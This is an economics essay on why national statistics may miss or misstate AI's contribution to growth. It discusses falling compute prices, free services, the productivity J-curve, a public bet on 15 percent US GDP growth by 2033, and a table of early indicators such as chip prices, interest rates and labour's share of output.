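### What the statistics could miss

Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the national accounts have no line for AI. Economists therefore have to estimate its effects indirectly, and their estimates can be too high or too low.

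Falling prices are the largest problem. A paper by economists including Anton Korinek, summarised in the newsletter Import AI, values the American AI sector at about $250 billion in 2025. Spending on AI computing rose 2.4-fold, from $90 billion in 2024 to $219 billion in 2025. After adjusting for better chips and algorithms, the paper estimates that AI output grew 2,271 percent in 2025, or nearly 24-fold. These figures imply that the price of a given amount of AI capability fell by about 90 percent in a year.

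Spending on AI computing averaged about 0.5 percent of GDP over the two years. Multiplying that share by the logarithm of the 24-fold rise (3.2) gives a rough estimate of 1.6 points of GDP growth, compared with 0.4 points if statisticians recorded only the rise in spending. The 1.2-point difference is an upper limit on the growth they would miss, because businesses buy much of this output to make other things, and GDP counts those things instead. A 90 percent fall in the price of last year's capability also may not give users ten times the benefit per dollar, because many of them want this year's model.

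Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. If statisticians treat the higher price of a better product purely as inflation, they understate real growth.

Free services show up even less in GDP. Someone who pays an accountant $300 for a tax return adds $300 to GDP. If a free chatbot does the return the next year, GDP loses that $300 unless the customer spends it on something else, even though the customer is no worse off. This is arguably correct accounting, because GDP measures market production rather than wellbeing, but it means that AI could improve people's lives a good deal without raising GDP growth.

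Intangible investment makes measured productivity growth look too low at first and too high later. Suppose a firm assigns 10 of its 100 workers to redesign its processes around AI. Output falls by 10 percent while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops, even though the firm is building something valuable. Once the new processes work, output rises with no recorded investment to explain it, and measured productivity growth overstates the true gain. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and Soto and colleagues cite it as one reason gains from earlier technologies lagged investment by years.

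None of these errors could hide an explosion for long. If true growth were 10 percent a year and statisticians recorded 2 percent, actual output would be almost 50 percent larger than measured output after five years. Errors of about a percentage point a year are much more plausible, and they are about as large as the changes in growth that would take decades to detect even with perfect data.

### The 15 percent bet

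Moll's wager with people who expect faster growth is about a rise large enough to be detected despite these problems. According to EconoTimes, which cites a roundup by the economist Arnold Kling, Moll pays $80,000 if real US GDP per person rises at least 15 percent in one year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. He receives $20,000 if it doesn't. The philosopher Will MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bet that it will. Robin Hanson is on Moll's side, although his growth modes imply an economy that will one day double within weeks.

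At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even at a probability of 20 percent, so Moll should accept it if he thinks the chance is lower, and MacAskill and Patel should accept it if they think the chance is higher. We can't infer more than this from the odds. Moll believes growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely, which would justify much longer odds. MacAskill and Patel may also need a probability well over 20 percent to find the bet attractive, since $80,000 would matter less to them in a world where everyone was rapidly getting richer.

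Measuring from the previous peak rules out a rebound from a slump, but causes other than AI, such as a wartime mobilisation, could still settle the bet. American output grew by more than 15 percent a year from 1941 to 1943 as the country armed for war.

In peacetime, a year of 15 percent growth would be more than five standard deviations above the trend. That one observation would be enough to reject an unchanged average, but it would not show that the growth would last. If no such year comes before 2034, believers in an explosion should lower their estimates, but by less than sceptics might hope. Someone who gives an explosion this century a 30 percent chance, with half of that chance falling before 2034, should lower the estimate to 0.15/0.85, or 18 percent. Moll would also win the bet if growth were 8 percent a year, even though that would refute the 2 percent argument.

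### Signs that should come earlier

New technologies usually get better and cheaper first, then firms invest in and adopt them, and national productivity rises only later. Soto and colleagues use this sequence to organise public data that could reveal a transition before GDP does. The table includes most of their indicators and adds interest rates and labour's share of output.

| Indicator | What would point to a new regime | What else could explain it |
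|---|---|---|
| Length of software tasks AI can complete | Similar progress in other kinds of work | Benchmarks that don't resemble real jobs |
| Prices of AI chips and memory | Falling costs while use keeps growing | A glut after overbuilding |
| Data-centre construction and computer investment | Growth that continues as revenue arrives | A bubble |
| Share of firms using AI | More intensive use, not only more users | Light or experimental use |
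| Productivity in exposed industries | A gap with other industries that widens for years | Different trends before AI |
| Hiring, vacancies and layoffs in exposed jobs | Fewer workers while output rises | An ordinary downturn |
| Real interest rates | A rise because people expect to be much richer | Heavy borrowing, by firms or governments |
| Labour's share of output | A long fall as machines replace workers | Higher profit margins |

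The early indicators are moving quickly but are the least conclusive. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, finds that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months. Even when a model can do a task, though, fitting it into a firm's workflow may cost too much. Memory chips have become a bottleneck, and Soto and colleagues suggest following Korean export prices because two Korean companies make about 70 percent of the world's main type of memory chip.

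Interest rates are also hard to interpret, because a rise driven by data-centre investment would reflect competition for funds today rather than a belief in faster growth later. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that this investment is pushing rates up, but that weaker housing investment offsets the effect for now. It also finds no clear sign yet that AI is lowering prices in general.

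Labour's share of output is closer to the mechanism behind models of explosive growth, in which machines replace workers instead of helping them. BLS put the share at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose 18.7 percent in the year to that quarter, so higher profit margins may explain much of the recent fall. A stronger sign of a new regime would be a share that kept falling for years while growth in output per hour sped up across many industries. Manufacturing productivity, however, was 0.1 percent lower in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.
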